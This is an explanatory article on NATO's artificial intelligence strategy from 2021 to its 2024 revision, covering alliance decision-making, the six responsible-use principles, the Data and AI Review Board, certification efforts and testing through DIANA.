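# NATO's artificial intelligence strategy and its revision, 2021 to 2026

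## The 2021 strategy and how NATO makes policy on AI

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of 32 European and North American states, adopted its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in October 2021. It announced an update in November 2023, and its members' leaders endorsed the revised text at their Washington summit in July 2024. The 2024 text was still current at the end of November 2026, according to the list of technology policies in NATO's *Innovation and technology*.

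The 2021 strategy is still in use. NATO lists it alongside the revised strategy, and it is the source of NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence. The member states, or Allies, each control their own armed forces and AI systems. NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies are called the NATO Enterprise. This distinction matters for any AI policy because NATO can instruct the Enterprise but has to persuade the Allies.

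### Basic terms

NATO (2020) described AI in its magazine, NATO Review, as the ability of machines to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, drawing conclusions or making predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (Gray and Ertan, 2021), a survey for the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, distinguishes two kinds of AI system. Older "knowledge-based" systems follow if-then rules written by human experts, and they fail in situations the rules do not cover. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a statistical model finds patterns in a large set of examples and applies them to new cases. For instance, a model trained on labelled photographs of mobile missile bases may recognise another such base in a drone's pictures.

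Generative AI is AI that produces text, computer code, images or audio. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In the revised strategy, NATO contrasts such multi-purpose models with "narrow AI", which performs one task. The public summary of the 2021 strategy contains neither "generative AI" nor "frontier model". Ministers approved that strategy about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

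Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together and exchange data. Two armies may each have a good model for planning supplies and still be unable to combine the results, because they label their data differently or cannot legally share it. *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that commanders may base decisions on old or irrelevant information if the relevant data does not reach the system in time.

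### How NATO decides

NATO makes decisions by consensus, without voting. Governments consult until they have a text that all of them can accept, and this rule applies from NATO's highest political body down to every subordinate committee. According to the Finnish government's site Finland Abroad, a matter is settled once no member actively opposes the decision. The rule is a custom, and the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) points out in a memo that the founding treaty of 1949 does not mention it. Some US senators proposed abolishing the rule in 2003, after the Allies fell out over the war in Iraq, but they did not succeed.

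The North Atlantic Council is NATO's highest political body, and every Ally has a seat on it. Ambassadors, ministers or heads of state and government may represent their countries, and a decision has the same standing at each level. Defence ministers endorsed the 2021 AI strategy and national leaders endorsed the 2024 revision, but this does not make the revision more binding.

Lower-level committees do most of the detailed work. The lead committee for AI is the Digital Policy Committee, which brings together senior national representatives, NATO's two strategic commands and other interested NATO bodies. According to NATO's *Digital Policy Committee (DPC)*, the committee meets twice a year to set objectives and decide on key policies, while national representatives meet regularly in between and a permanent staff helps to prepare recommendations. Until December 2023 it was called the C3 Board,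 which the Council created in 1996 to deal with consultation, command and control.

Gray and Ertan note that consensus among 30 members (the number in 2021) takes time, particularly on contentious matters, and that Allies hesitate to share information that might reveal an advantage or a weakness. That reluctance extends to AI applications and the data used to train them. Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, wrote in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that AI could speed up the analysis of intelligence and so help 30 governments understand a crisis quickly, but that some of them might see the faster pace as a way around the Council's political control.

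### What a strategy can bind

A NATO strategy is a political agreement, and NATO has no authority to make a member follow it, as Gray and Ertan observe. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 gives the clearest official account of what such a document can do. It has a regulatory function for NATO Enterprise bodies, which "shall strive" to achieve its objectives and must apply its principles, and an advisory function for Allies, which receive advice and strong encouragement (NATO, 2026). The advice becomes mandatory when a country joins the shared networks that NATO sets up for political and military consultation and for its operations. A government may therefore disregard the advice at home, but it cannot bring a system that ignores the common rules into a NATO mission network.

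The arrangement for AI is similar. Ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to turn the six principles into practical checks. In the board's founding text, NATO commits its Enterprise to comply with a certification standard once the board issues one, while Allies "may choose" to use the board's tools.

NATO has one stronger instrument for influencing what Allies buy and build, the NATO Defence Planning Process, which runs in four-year cycles. Allies first agree on political guidance that sets the number, scale and type of operations the alliance should be able to conduct. The strategic commands then identify the capabilities these operations would need and divide them among the Allies as Capability Targets. The other Allies examine each Ally's package of targets. They decide by "consensus minus one" instead of the usual consensus, so an Ally cannot veto its own package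 if all the others agree to it. Defence ministers then commit to including the targets in their national planning.

NATO then helps the Allies meet their targets, partly through multinational projects, and reviews the results twice in each cycle. Every Ally fills in a survey on its forces, plans and spending. NATO staff write an assessment of each country, and the other Allies examine it, again without a veto for the country concerned.

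This process can give some force to a general aim such as "adopt AI", because once the aim becomes a target for a particular country, that country must account for its progress to its peers. NATO's 2024 text promises "measurable steps" through commitments in defence planning. The public summary of 2021 has no equivalent. The process leaves national sovereignty intact, however, and NATO's description of it includes no penalty for a missed target. Numerical pledges have the same limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Members Sign Up for More Spending* reported that the 2025 promise to spend 5 percent of national output on defence came with annual plans and a review in 2029, but that NATO still had no means to compel members to keep it.

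### From a roadmap to a strategy, 2019 to 2021

At the start of 2020 NATO had no agreed policy on AI. Hill recounts that its ambassadors and military representatives had discussed new technologies at informal workshops in 2018 and 2019, while individual Allies developed their own principles. France had published three for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human command. The US Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The two sets shared some vocabulary, but Hill doubted that the governments would agree on how to apply it to a specific military use, and warned of "a lack of meeting of the minds."

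NATO at first treated AI as one of several new technologies. In December 2019 its leaders agreed a roadmap for "emerging and disruptive technologies" with seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. The roadmap organised work and let Allies consider what each technology would mean for deterrence and for the forces they needed. In July 2020 the secretary general set up an advisory group of 12 outside experts.

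In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", an overarching strategy for these technologies. It was meant to foster a coherent approach to developing and adopting technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to protect the Allies against hostile use of such technologies and interference in their own research and industry. The AI strategy that followed eight months later has the same two aims.

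NATO's Innovation Unit contributed a distinction between three levels of AI, which its deputy head set out in an article in NATO's magazine in November 2020. The distinction comes from the research organisation RAND. Enterprise AI, a term unrelated to the NATO Enterprise, runs financial or personnel systems in tightly controlled settings, where a failure is unlikely to kill anyone. Operational AI works in missions, for example as the control software of an unmanned vehicle, and its failure can be critical. Mission support AI lies between the two and includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence work. The distinction allows stricter care where more is at stake. The 2021 strategy refers to all three levels, but its principles apply to every type of AI application without grading the applications by risk.

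In March 2021, David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, previewed the strategy in an interview with Politico. He said it would cover ethical operation and military applications, and would give Allies a platform to test whether their AI was "up to NATO standards". VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up* mentioned the interview when the strategy came out.

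NATO defence ministers agreed to the strategy on 21 October 2021, together with the alliance's first policy on the use of data (NATO, 2021). Some press accounts instead date the strategy to the summit of NATO leaders in Brussels on 14 June 2021. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), for example, reports that the leaders issued it there. After the summit, however, NATO described itself as "currently finalizing" the strategy. At the summit, leaders agreed to launch the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which runs competitions for companies with promising technologies, and to establish the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. The defence ministers also met in Brussels, which may be why the two meetings were confused.

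### The four aims

NATO released a summary of the strategy the day after the ministers' decision. The summary lists four aims. NATO wants to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI for Allied defence. It wants to speed up adoption of AI and make it an ordinary part of developing military capabilities, in a way that improves interoperability. It wants to protect the Allies' AI technologies and ability to innovate. And it wants to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

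An adversary can attack Allied AI by slipping false examples into the data from which a model learns, a practice known as data poisoning. Gray and Ertan cite a study in which poisoning 3 percent of the data raised an algorithm's error rate from 12 to 23 percent. Other researchers made an image classifier mistake a machine gun for a helicopter by altering a few pixels. To address such threats, NATO states in its strategy that it and the Allies "should develop" security certification requirements for AI, including threat analysis methods and tailored audits that stress-test a system.

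The summary has less detail on malicious use. It warns of risks to critical infrastructure and civil preparedness, and of disinformation that would turn the public in Allied countries against military AI. It does not discuss the mass production of convincing text or images, which the 2024 revision covers.

National test centres, working under DIANA, could support the strategy. Under the strategy, NATO and the Allies would hold regular high-level talks with technology companies, since industry and universities lead the development of AI. NATO would assess risks or impacts before deploying AI, and would work with civilian standards bodies to make military and civilian standards compatible.

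Officials first had modest uses in mind. Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in Army Technology, listed mission planning, maintenance and logistics, combining and analysing data, cyber defence and back-office work. More complex operational uses were to follow in phases as political acceptance grew.

### The six principles

The Allies and NATO committed themselves to six principles for any AI application they develop or consider for deployment, at every stage of its life. NATO calls the principles a "baseline". They do not change existing legal obligations, and some Allies already had principles of their own. Five of the six have close counterparts in the American list of 2020, and NATO added the sixth, lawfulness. The summary's wording affects commanders, developers and buyers, though it does not divide duties between them.

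#### Lawfulness

AI applications must comply with national and international law, including human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law governing the conduct of war), "as applicable". A commander given a list of possible targets by an AI system must still apply the ordinary rules to each one, and above all judge whether it is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A buyer needs a legal review of the system before it enters service.

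The words "as applicable" matter because the Allies have not all joined the same treaties. Hill refers to NATO's tradition of "legal interoperability", under which each state in an operation follows the rules that bind it, and NATO does not insist on one common body of law. An AI tool that is lawful for one Ally to use could therefore be unlawful for another in the same operation.

#### Responsibility and accountability

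The strategy requires people to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. A commander cannot blame the software for a wrongful strike, so every use needs an identifiable person in charge.

Assigning a person is easier than making sure the person exercises judgment. Gray and Ertan describe research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer too much. In a flight simulator, pilots with a good but imperfect autopilot made more mistakes and tended to miss problems it did not flag. For a commander, taking responsibility seriously therefore includes giving operators enough time and training to question the machine's output.

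#### Explainability and traceability

AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. Either NATO or national authorities may check the applications. Developers have to record which data they used, how they built and tested the model, and what it did in service. Buyers should secure access to those records in the contract, because they may have no other way to investigate a failure.

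Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent advances in AI, make this principle hard to satisfy. An engineer can observe a network's inputs and outputs, but the computation between them may involve billions of connections. The word "appropriately" permits a system that nobody can fully explain, and the summary gives no measure of how much explanation is enough.

#### Reliability

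Every application must have an explicit, well-defined use case and be tested for safety, security and robustness within that use case for as long as it is in service. Developers must therefore state what the system is for, and buyers must pay for new tests when the software or its surroundings change. If a commander uses the system for something else, the tests do not cover that use.

Gray and Ertan retell two accidents in Iraq in 2003 that show what can happen when conditions differ from those a system was designed for. An American Patriot air defence system classified a British fighter as an incoming missile, partly because the aircraft's identification signal was not on, and the operators authorised the shot. Days later a Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile and shot down an American fighter. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among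 the Patriot units. The Patriot did not use machine learning, but newer systems can be brittle too, and military developers often lack real data and have to train their models on simulations.

#### Governability

The principle of governability requires people to use AI applications for their intended functions. The applications must allow for suitable interaction between human and machine, for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for steps such as switching a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2020 article uses governability to show how a principle becomes a design requirement. If an operator must be able to disengage a system, engineers have to build in that ability, testers have to try it out, and commanders have to make sure that somebody with the authority to intervene is watching.

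The principle does not require a human to approve each action. It would permit a supervised system to act by itself, provided that people can notice a malfunction and stop it. In practice, it is hard to do this in time with weapons that react within seconds.

#### Bias mitigation

Developers and users must take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. NATO mentions bias based on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. A developer should check whether the training data represents the people and places the system will meet. A buyer can ask for error rates by group as well as an average. A commander should know where, or for whom, the system performs badly. The summary sets no level of bias above which a system would be unfit for use.

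### Criticisms and replies

The first complaint was that NATO had published only a summary of the strategy. Angshuman Kaushik (2021) made this point in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute a month after the ministers' decision. Van Weel presented even the summary as unusual. "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," he told a webinar in December 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and he said NATO had gone public to "bridge a gap of distrust" about military AI. The 2024 summary shows that the first strategy contained six "Outcomes" as well as its four aims. The 2021 summary does not list them, so outsiders could not read the results against which NATO meant to measure itself.

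Kaushik also found the wording too loose, because "appropriate levels" of judgment and "appropriately understandable" systems need explaining before anyone can say whether a product complies. CSIS likewise says that all six principles need detailed guidance from NATO, and adds that the Allies differ in their ethical views, sense of the threat and infrastructure. NATO officials have not really disputed this. They presented the principles as a starting point, and the summary calls them "foundational" to more detailed practices still to come. Nikos Loutas, who leads NATO's data and AI policy, stressed in TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI* that 30 sovereign states had agreed on them and that "the focus is now on putting them in practice". That is a fair defence of the text as a first step, but it makes the value of the principles depend on the guidance that follows.

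The strategy does not address lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and this omission is harder to attribute to an early stage of drafting. Kaushik asked what responsible use would mean for such weapons, and whether an Ally could itself count as a malicious "state actor", citing reports that Turkey had used AI-controlled drones in Libya. Before the strategy existed, Hill had offered two explanations for NATO's reticence. Governments were already discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, and Allies may not have wanted to duplicate the talks. Hill thought it more likely that the technology of the time was suited to more routine uses, such as sifting surveillance data and defending networks. Either may explain the omission, but neither explains how the principles would apply to an autonomous weapon that an Ally fields.

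NATO has no way to enforce AI standards, CSIS notes. Van Weel's response was that "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well", and that they have to be part of a project from the first idea to delivery. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he described a network of test centres, located with universities, where Allies developing AI together could have it checked against NATO protocols. Loutas later pointed to the Data and AI Review Board as the means to ensure that the principles are "not just theoretical", in the words of Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Tests and a board can establish whether a system meets a standard, but they cannot oblige a government to submit a system for testing or review. NATO may have more influence through its old role in military standardisation. Gray and Ertan describe its standardisation office as the largest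 body of its kind, and a country that wants its equipment to work with everyone else's has its own reason to conform.

Soare, quoted by Army Technology, said the Allies themselves were split. Some were dissatisfied with how little detail the six principles contain, while others feared that too much stress on norms would give rivals a technological advantage. Van Weel leaned towards the second group on one point. He accepted that military AI needs regulation but warned against rules that would leave the Allies unable to defend themselves. His example was a swarm of AI-guided drones attacking a city or its water supply, which he thought only AI could counter. Because 30 governments had to accept the text, it could hardly satisfy both groups, and general wording was the likely result.

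Soare also objected that the strategy had no dedicated funding and did not make clear which NATO and national bodies would do what. The strategy would have to draw on NATO's common budget and on other sources such as the NATO Innovation Fund, and some NATO agencies worried that they would lose part of their own budgets to it. The fund was a doubtful substitute for dedicated funding, because it exists to invest in start-ups, not to pay for NATO's own testing, training or data.

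## 2022 to 2023: turning principles into checks, and the announcement of an update

On 13 October 2022, NATO defence ministers gave a new body, the Data and AI Review Board, the job of turning the 2021 strategy's six principles into something an engineer or a buyer could apply. The strategy had left open who would do this. The board's remit covers AI and data projects across the NATO Enterprise. According to NATO, the organisation was already piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis at the time.

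### The Data and AI Review Board

At the same meeting, ministers approved NATO's first implementation plan for autonomy, and the Allies approved a vision of NATO's digital transformation by 2030. The board therefore began its work while NATO was trying to adopt AI faster, and under its founding text it must not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

Each Ally nominates one member of the board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO wanted expertise in computer science, engineering, law, philosophy and the social sciences. The board first met on 7 February 2023. The national representatives and NATO specialists at the meeting included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts. Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, took part as invitees.

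The board's first task is to produce toolkits for responsible AI, including a certification standard. People who run AI projects in the Enterprise must also periodically assess them against the six principles. The board shares what it learns with the Allies.

The review board's founding text mentions no power to approve or block projects. NATO's Nikos Loutas said the board sets limits as well as giving guidance, according to the Philippine News Agency. But self-assessment is a weak control, because the person judging a project is usually the one who wants it to succeed. A certification standard could partly make up for this by specifying what evidence project leaders need.

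### The certification standard

The board started work on the standard at its first meeting. NATO said the standard would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. It would apply to data analysis projects as well as AI, and would help companies and institutions make sure that new projects respected international law and NATO's values. NATO gave the board until the end of 2023, less than eleven months, to finish it.

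NATO planned a "process standard", which sets out the steps people should follow when they develop and use a product. A product standard instead sets a result, which for a helmet might be how hard a blow it must absorb. A process standard for helmets would require the factory to test them, keep records and have somebody sign them off. A process standard makes sense for AI because no single error rate could suit both a program that orders spare parts and one that recognises tanks. But a team can follow every step and still produce a system that performs badly.

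### An invented example: 590 alerts

This example is fictional and does not describe a NATO system. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, scans drone images of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are hostile. It catches 95 percent of the hostile vehicles, missing five, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which produces 495 false alerts. The officer on duty therefore receives 590 alerts, of which only 95 (16 percent) are correct.

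The classifier sorted 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate. Its alerts are so often wrong because hostile vehicles are rare. If *h* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *c* the share of hostile vehicles the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*). The table below changes only the number of hostile vehicles.

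| Hostile vehicles among 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

To meet the reliability principle, the developers might define the classifier's use as flagging vehicles for a person to review. It would do this fairly well, since it flags 590 of 10,000 vehicles and misses only five hostile ones. It would be far too inaccurate for choosing targets, because about five out of six alerts are wrong. Testers would also need a realistic mix of vehicles. If half the vehicles in their test were hostile, 95 percent of the alerts would be right, and the officer would expect the same in the field. New terrain, weather or camouflage would require new tests.

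Under the principle of explainability and traceability, each alert should show the officer the original image, the place and time, and a plain statement that only about one alert in six is right under these conditions. A label reading "95 percent" beside the vehicle would mislead the officer. The system should also record which version of the classifier raised the alert and what the officer decided, so that investigators can work out how a mistake happened. None of this requires explaining every calculation inside the classifier.

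For governability, the officer must be able to reject an alert or ask for a second look before anyone acts on it. Suppose a drone crew checks all 590 vehicles and has the same error rates as the classifier, but makes its mistakes independently. The crew would confirm about 90 of the hostile vehicles and about 25 of the others, so 78 percent of the confirmed alerts would be right. Real crews would probably do worse because of automation bias. At two minutes per alert, the work would take almost 20 hours. A supervisor must also monitor the classifier itself, so that if it suddenly raised 2,000 alerts on similar traffic, the supervisor would notice and could switch it off.

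Someone still has to decide how many errors are acceptable. The six principles set no figure, and a process standard need not set one either. But a standard could require the team to measure and record the share of correct alerts and to name the person who accepted it. Checking whether the team had done this would be much easier than checking whether a system is "appropriately understandable".

### What became of the standard and the toolkit

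In late November 2023, NATO's David van Weel still expected the board to finish the standard by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). NATO does not appear to have announced its completion since. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May 2024 presentation from NATO headquarters, listed the board's creation among the milestones of NATO's technology policy, but no finished standard. It also listed, as a challenge, that technology was developing faster than rules and standards.

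The revised strategy of July 2024 does not mention a finished standard either. In it, NATO promises a "growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes, and other tools", and still has to develop recommendations on how to test and certify AI. NATO's timeline of its technology policies, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the meeting where the board began work on the standard but has no later entry for it.

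*Encoded Bias*, McDermid's opinion piece for the NATO Association of Canada, also describes the certification framework as still in development. It adds that NATO has no overarching standard for monitoring whether military AI systems reduce bias, even though companies in its DIANA programme are already developing such systems. McDermid cites as progress a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a way to assess AI systems against all six principles, drawing on an existing model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. Problems remain, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. Researchers were still proposing ways to measure compliance in 2026, so the original deadline was probably too optimistic.

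The board most likely missed its deadline and worked on narrower tools instead. NATO may also have finished a standard for internal use without announcing it, since it publishes few of its working documents. Either way, a company that wants to sell AI to NATO has no public standard to check its product against.

NATO made more progress on the toolkit, with American help. In November 2023 the US Department of Defense published its Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive online checklist that guides project managers through the relevant laws, ethical rules and good practice. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, told a conference in 2024 that his team had developed a version with NATO, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (2024). They started from the American checklist and matched it to NATO's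 six principles. Johnson said the NATO version was not publicly available, so outsiders cannot see what questions it contains or how demanding they are.

The American original gives some idea of the contents. It lists more than 70 existing tools and draws on guidance from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a set of webinar slides. The toolkit was then still an early version of a web application. The Pentagon wanted it to give Allies a common framework for "assurance cases", documented arguments that a system is fit for its use, backed by evidence such as test results.

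Johnson hoped shared methods would save time. He said the United States might not have to repeat the work if another country had certified a model through a process that matched the American one. This would help NATO a good deal, because each Ally may otherwise want to examine a system before connecting it to its own systems. But governments would have to trust each other's testing and overcome their reluctance to share the results. In 2024 Johnson's team was still developing a version of the toolkit for generative AI, the technology that had led NATO to reopen its strategy a year earlier.

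### The announcement of November 2023

Van Weel announced the update at a press roundtable on 28 November 2023, and C4ISRNET, an American news site on military technology, reported it two days later. The article misspells his name as "van Wheel". NATO intended to revise the strategy, which was a political text. The article also discusses "the standard" without explaining that this was a separate document, the set of checks that the board was already writing.

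Van Weel said that NATO would review the strategy in 2024 and eventually adopt a new version, which would "in part include language around generative AI". He said NATO would make the new text "as public as we can", to tell the public and people working in AI what it expected. That wording allowed NATO to publish only a summary again, as it did in July 2024.

Van Weel had already raised the use of AI in cyberattacks in December 2022, when he told Euronews (2022) that attackers could use it to try to break into networks. He said NATO wanted to be an ethical user of AI but could not guarantee that its opponents would be. In November 2023 he described the use of AI by both attackers and defenders as the "most acute change" to come in the cyber domain, according to Nover's *NATO’s virtual battlefield misses AI*, which also reported the planned update.

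C4ISRNET gave two reasons to worry about generative AI in particular. The first is that these models need a lot of data, which makes it more likely that hostile actors will obtain or misuse sensitive intelligence. For instance, an officer might paste a confidential report into a commercial chatbot, sending it outside NATO's control. The second is that attackers could then use confidential documents to spread misleading claims or produce deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings. The article does not attribute these general concerns to van Weel.

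The other threats in the article were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and government agencies. Van Weel pointed to continuing Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and energy infrastructure, which he thought would become even more critical as winter approached. The article does not claim that Russia used AI in these attacks. Van Weel said, "We will need AI to defend ourselves." NATO was already using AI to find weak points in networks and detect unusual access to data.

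### The Microsoft figures

To show the scale of the problem, C4ISRNET cited a Microsoft report and wrote that 120 countries had suffered cyberattacks over the previous year and that nearly half of the targets were NATO member states. That share is wrong, though the number of countries is about right.

Both figures come from Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2023), which covers July 2022 to June 2023. Microsoft observed state-sponsored cyber activity against organisations in more than 120 countries and territories. Most of it consisted of scouting networks, breaking into them and stealing data, and only a small fraction destroyed data.

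The "nearly half" figure appears to come from the report's chapter on Russia. Microsoft saw a spike in activity against Western organisations in April and May 2023, when about 46 percent of the intrusions it observed targeted organisations in NATO countries. For the whole year, NATO countries' share of Russian intrusions was 36 percent and Ukraine's was 48 percent. Microsoft's online summary said that "at times" nearly half of the attacks targeted NATO members. C4ISRNET and Nover both left out "at times", which made a two-month peak look like a figure for the whole year.

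Even on the correct figures, NATO had good reason to worry. In May 2023 a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard sent emails to dozens of accounts at 12 international organisations, including NATO. Another group, Forest Blizzard, used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Outlook to get into defence and transport organisations in NATO countries. Critical infrastructure organisations received 41 percent of the warnings about state hackers that Microsoft sent to its online customers during the year.

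The figures, however, are weak evidence about AI. The Russian intrusions that Microsoft described relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and software flaws. Microsoft wrote that attackers were already using AI to refine such emails and make propaganda images, but it did not count these cases. It also sells security products and sees mainly what happens to its own customers. The case for adding generative AI to the strategy therefore depended more on what NATO expected attackers to do than on what they had already done.

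Around the time of the roundtable, NATO held a cyber defence exercise that simulated attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. Nover found no AI-enabled attacks in the exercise, and NATO said it would add AI to the training the following year.

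## July 2024: the revised strategy

NATO released its revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, while the leaders of its 32 members were meeting in Washington. As in 2021, it published only a summary, this time of 20 short paragraphs. Seven weeks earlier, Nguyen, an adviser on data and AI at NATO headquarters, had said in a presentation that the revision had "a focus on accelerating responsible adoption". The summary fits that description, since much of it is about getting AI into service and testing it, while much of the 2021 text was about NATO's principles.

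### What stayed and what changed

The revised strategy keeps the four aims of 2021, with small changes of wording. NATO had hoped in 2021 to speed up adoption through "proposals for" use cases, new structures and new programmes, but in 2024 it expected the "delivery" of use cases. It added risk management to the aim of protecting Allied AI, and replaced "malicious use of AI by state and non-state actors" with "adversarial use of AI". The six principles keep their names, and their 2021 definitions still apply because the new summary does not redefine them.

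The revised strategy lists nine outcomes that NATO wants to achieve, up from six in 2021. NATO says it updated the old outcomes and added new ones, but the 2021 summary left out the original six, so outsiders cannot tell which are new.

| Subject | 2021 summary | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Four | The same four, slightly reworded |
| Principles | Six, with definitions | The same six, by name only |
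| Outcomes | No list | Nine |
| Generative AI | No mention | In the opening paragraph |
| Defence planning | No mention | "Measurable steps" through Allies' commitments |
| DIANA's test centres | "Could support" NATO's AI ambition | NATO's testing arrangements "will utilize" them |
| Workforce | NATO's own AI specialists | Military and civilian staff across the alliance |
| Disinformation | A threat to public trust in military AI | A threat to elections, unity, morale and institutions |
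| Cyber defence | AI-enabled cyber defence to protect Allied AI | No mention |
| Security audits of AI | NATO and Allies "should develop" them | No mention |
| Risk assessment before deployment | NATO "will conduct" it | No mention |

The newer summary omits cyber defence, security audits and prior risk assessment, but those commitments probably still apply. NATO's innovation page still says that the two strategies together set out its aims. But a company or official who reads only the newer summary will not learn that NATO promised to assess risks before deploying AI.

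### Use cases, defence planning and staff

A use case is a specific job for an AI system, with known users and data. NATO wants "an increasing range" of use cases and specific requirements for the NATO Enterprise, so that trial projects lead to systems people use. Nguyen's presentation included a possible pilot project that would combine ships' identification signals, satellite images, and radar and sonar data to give Allies a shared picture of underwater activity. One use case might be a program that alerts an analyst when a ship slows above an undersea cable. The requirements would specify how quickly the alert must arrive and how many false alarms the analyst can handle.

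NATO also wants its use cases to benefit from the competition themes set by DIANA, its innovation accelerator. Undersea sensing and surveillance was one of the themes for the first group of companies DIANA chose, in 2023.

NATO can order its own agencies to work on such projects, but for the Allies' forces it relies on the Defence Planning Process, in which Allies accept targets and examine each other's progress. It wants "measurable steps" through this process to build AI into "appropriate Allied capabilities". For example, a country with a target for surveillance drones could also commit to having software by a set date that sorts the drones' images. At the next review, the other Allies could ask whether it had done so. The word "appropriate" leaves open which capabilities need AI, and Allies could disagree about that for every target.

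The strategy's intended outcome for staff is an "AI ready workforce across the Alliance". NATO expects to need retraining, new job roles, high-level expertise and technical experts who work more closely with military operations. Some of the training is basic, such as an AI masterclass that NATO's communications and information agency, NCIA, held to give senior leaders a shared vocabulary for AI and machine learning.

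Recruitment may be harder than training. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024), which draws on interviews with officials in Brussels, describes young programmers who prefer technology companies and often do not want to work on military projects. In October 2022, several robotics manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products, which prompted NATO officials to think about their reputation in the private sector. Ministries also need technically skilled people to judge what they buy. In the summary, NATO promises "AI talent development" but does not say how many people it will hire or train.

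### Testing and DIANA's test centres

NATO wants "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing shows how a system performs, and evaluation judges whether that is good enough for the task. Verification checks that the system matches its specification. Validation checks that the system meets its users' needs, which it may not do even if it matches the specification.

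The word "landscape" suggests a spread of laboratories, testers and methods in many countries, with no central NATO laboratory. According to the summary, NATO first needs a better understanding of the available services, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification functions, and would then recommend a baseline of good practice. NATO also writes that Allied testing facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application is safe and follows the six principles, which implies that not all of them could in 2024.

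The 2021 summary said that DIANA's test centres "could" support NATO's work, and the 2024 text says that they "will". Breaking Defense cited this change as a clear advance in the testing provisions, but that slightly overstates the difference. NATO had already said in the 2021 summary that its AI test centres "will develop best practices for Allies", and in 2024 it was still promising to develop a baseline of best practices.

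In March 2024, DIANA's network expanded from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 countries, according to NATO (2024). By 2026 it had 200, and DIANA's programme that year had 150 innovators, its largest group so far, according to NATO. Home countries nominated the centres, which are existing institutions belonging to governments, companies and universities.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much AI the network can test. The Belgian entries in NATO's *DIANA Network*, a list of the centres, include institutes for microelectronics, fluid dynamics, inflammation research and plant biology. All may be useful to a start-up with a new sensor or material, but most have no obvious role in checking an image classifier or a chatbot.

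The centres also have a different main purpose. DIANA's *Test Centres* describes them as a service for innovators in DIANA's own programme, who can apply for extra money to pay their fees. A start-up can use the centres to try out a product under different conditions and collect comments from users. If an army wanted an independent check of a large defence company's AI system, NATO would need to arrange access, payment and common test methods, and the summary covers only the methods.

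A second set of sites may suit military needs better. In June 2025, six Allies signed a letter of intent to establish a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. The range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first TEVV campaign in March 2026. It is unclear from NATO's timeline whether the campaign tested AI against the six principles.

NATO also promises "a growing range" of standards, assessment templates and review processes. In 2023 it talked mainly about a single certification standard. A range of smaller tools is easier to deliver, and a project manager may find a short template more useful than a long standard. But a supplier cannot use a completed template to show a buyer that it has met a common standard.

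### Interoperability

NATO wants "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance". Taken literally, this would mean making one ministry's payroll program work with another's drone software. Interoperability matters most when several countries' systems inform the same decision.

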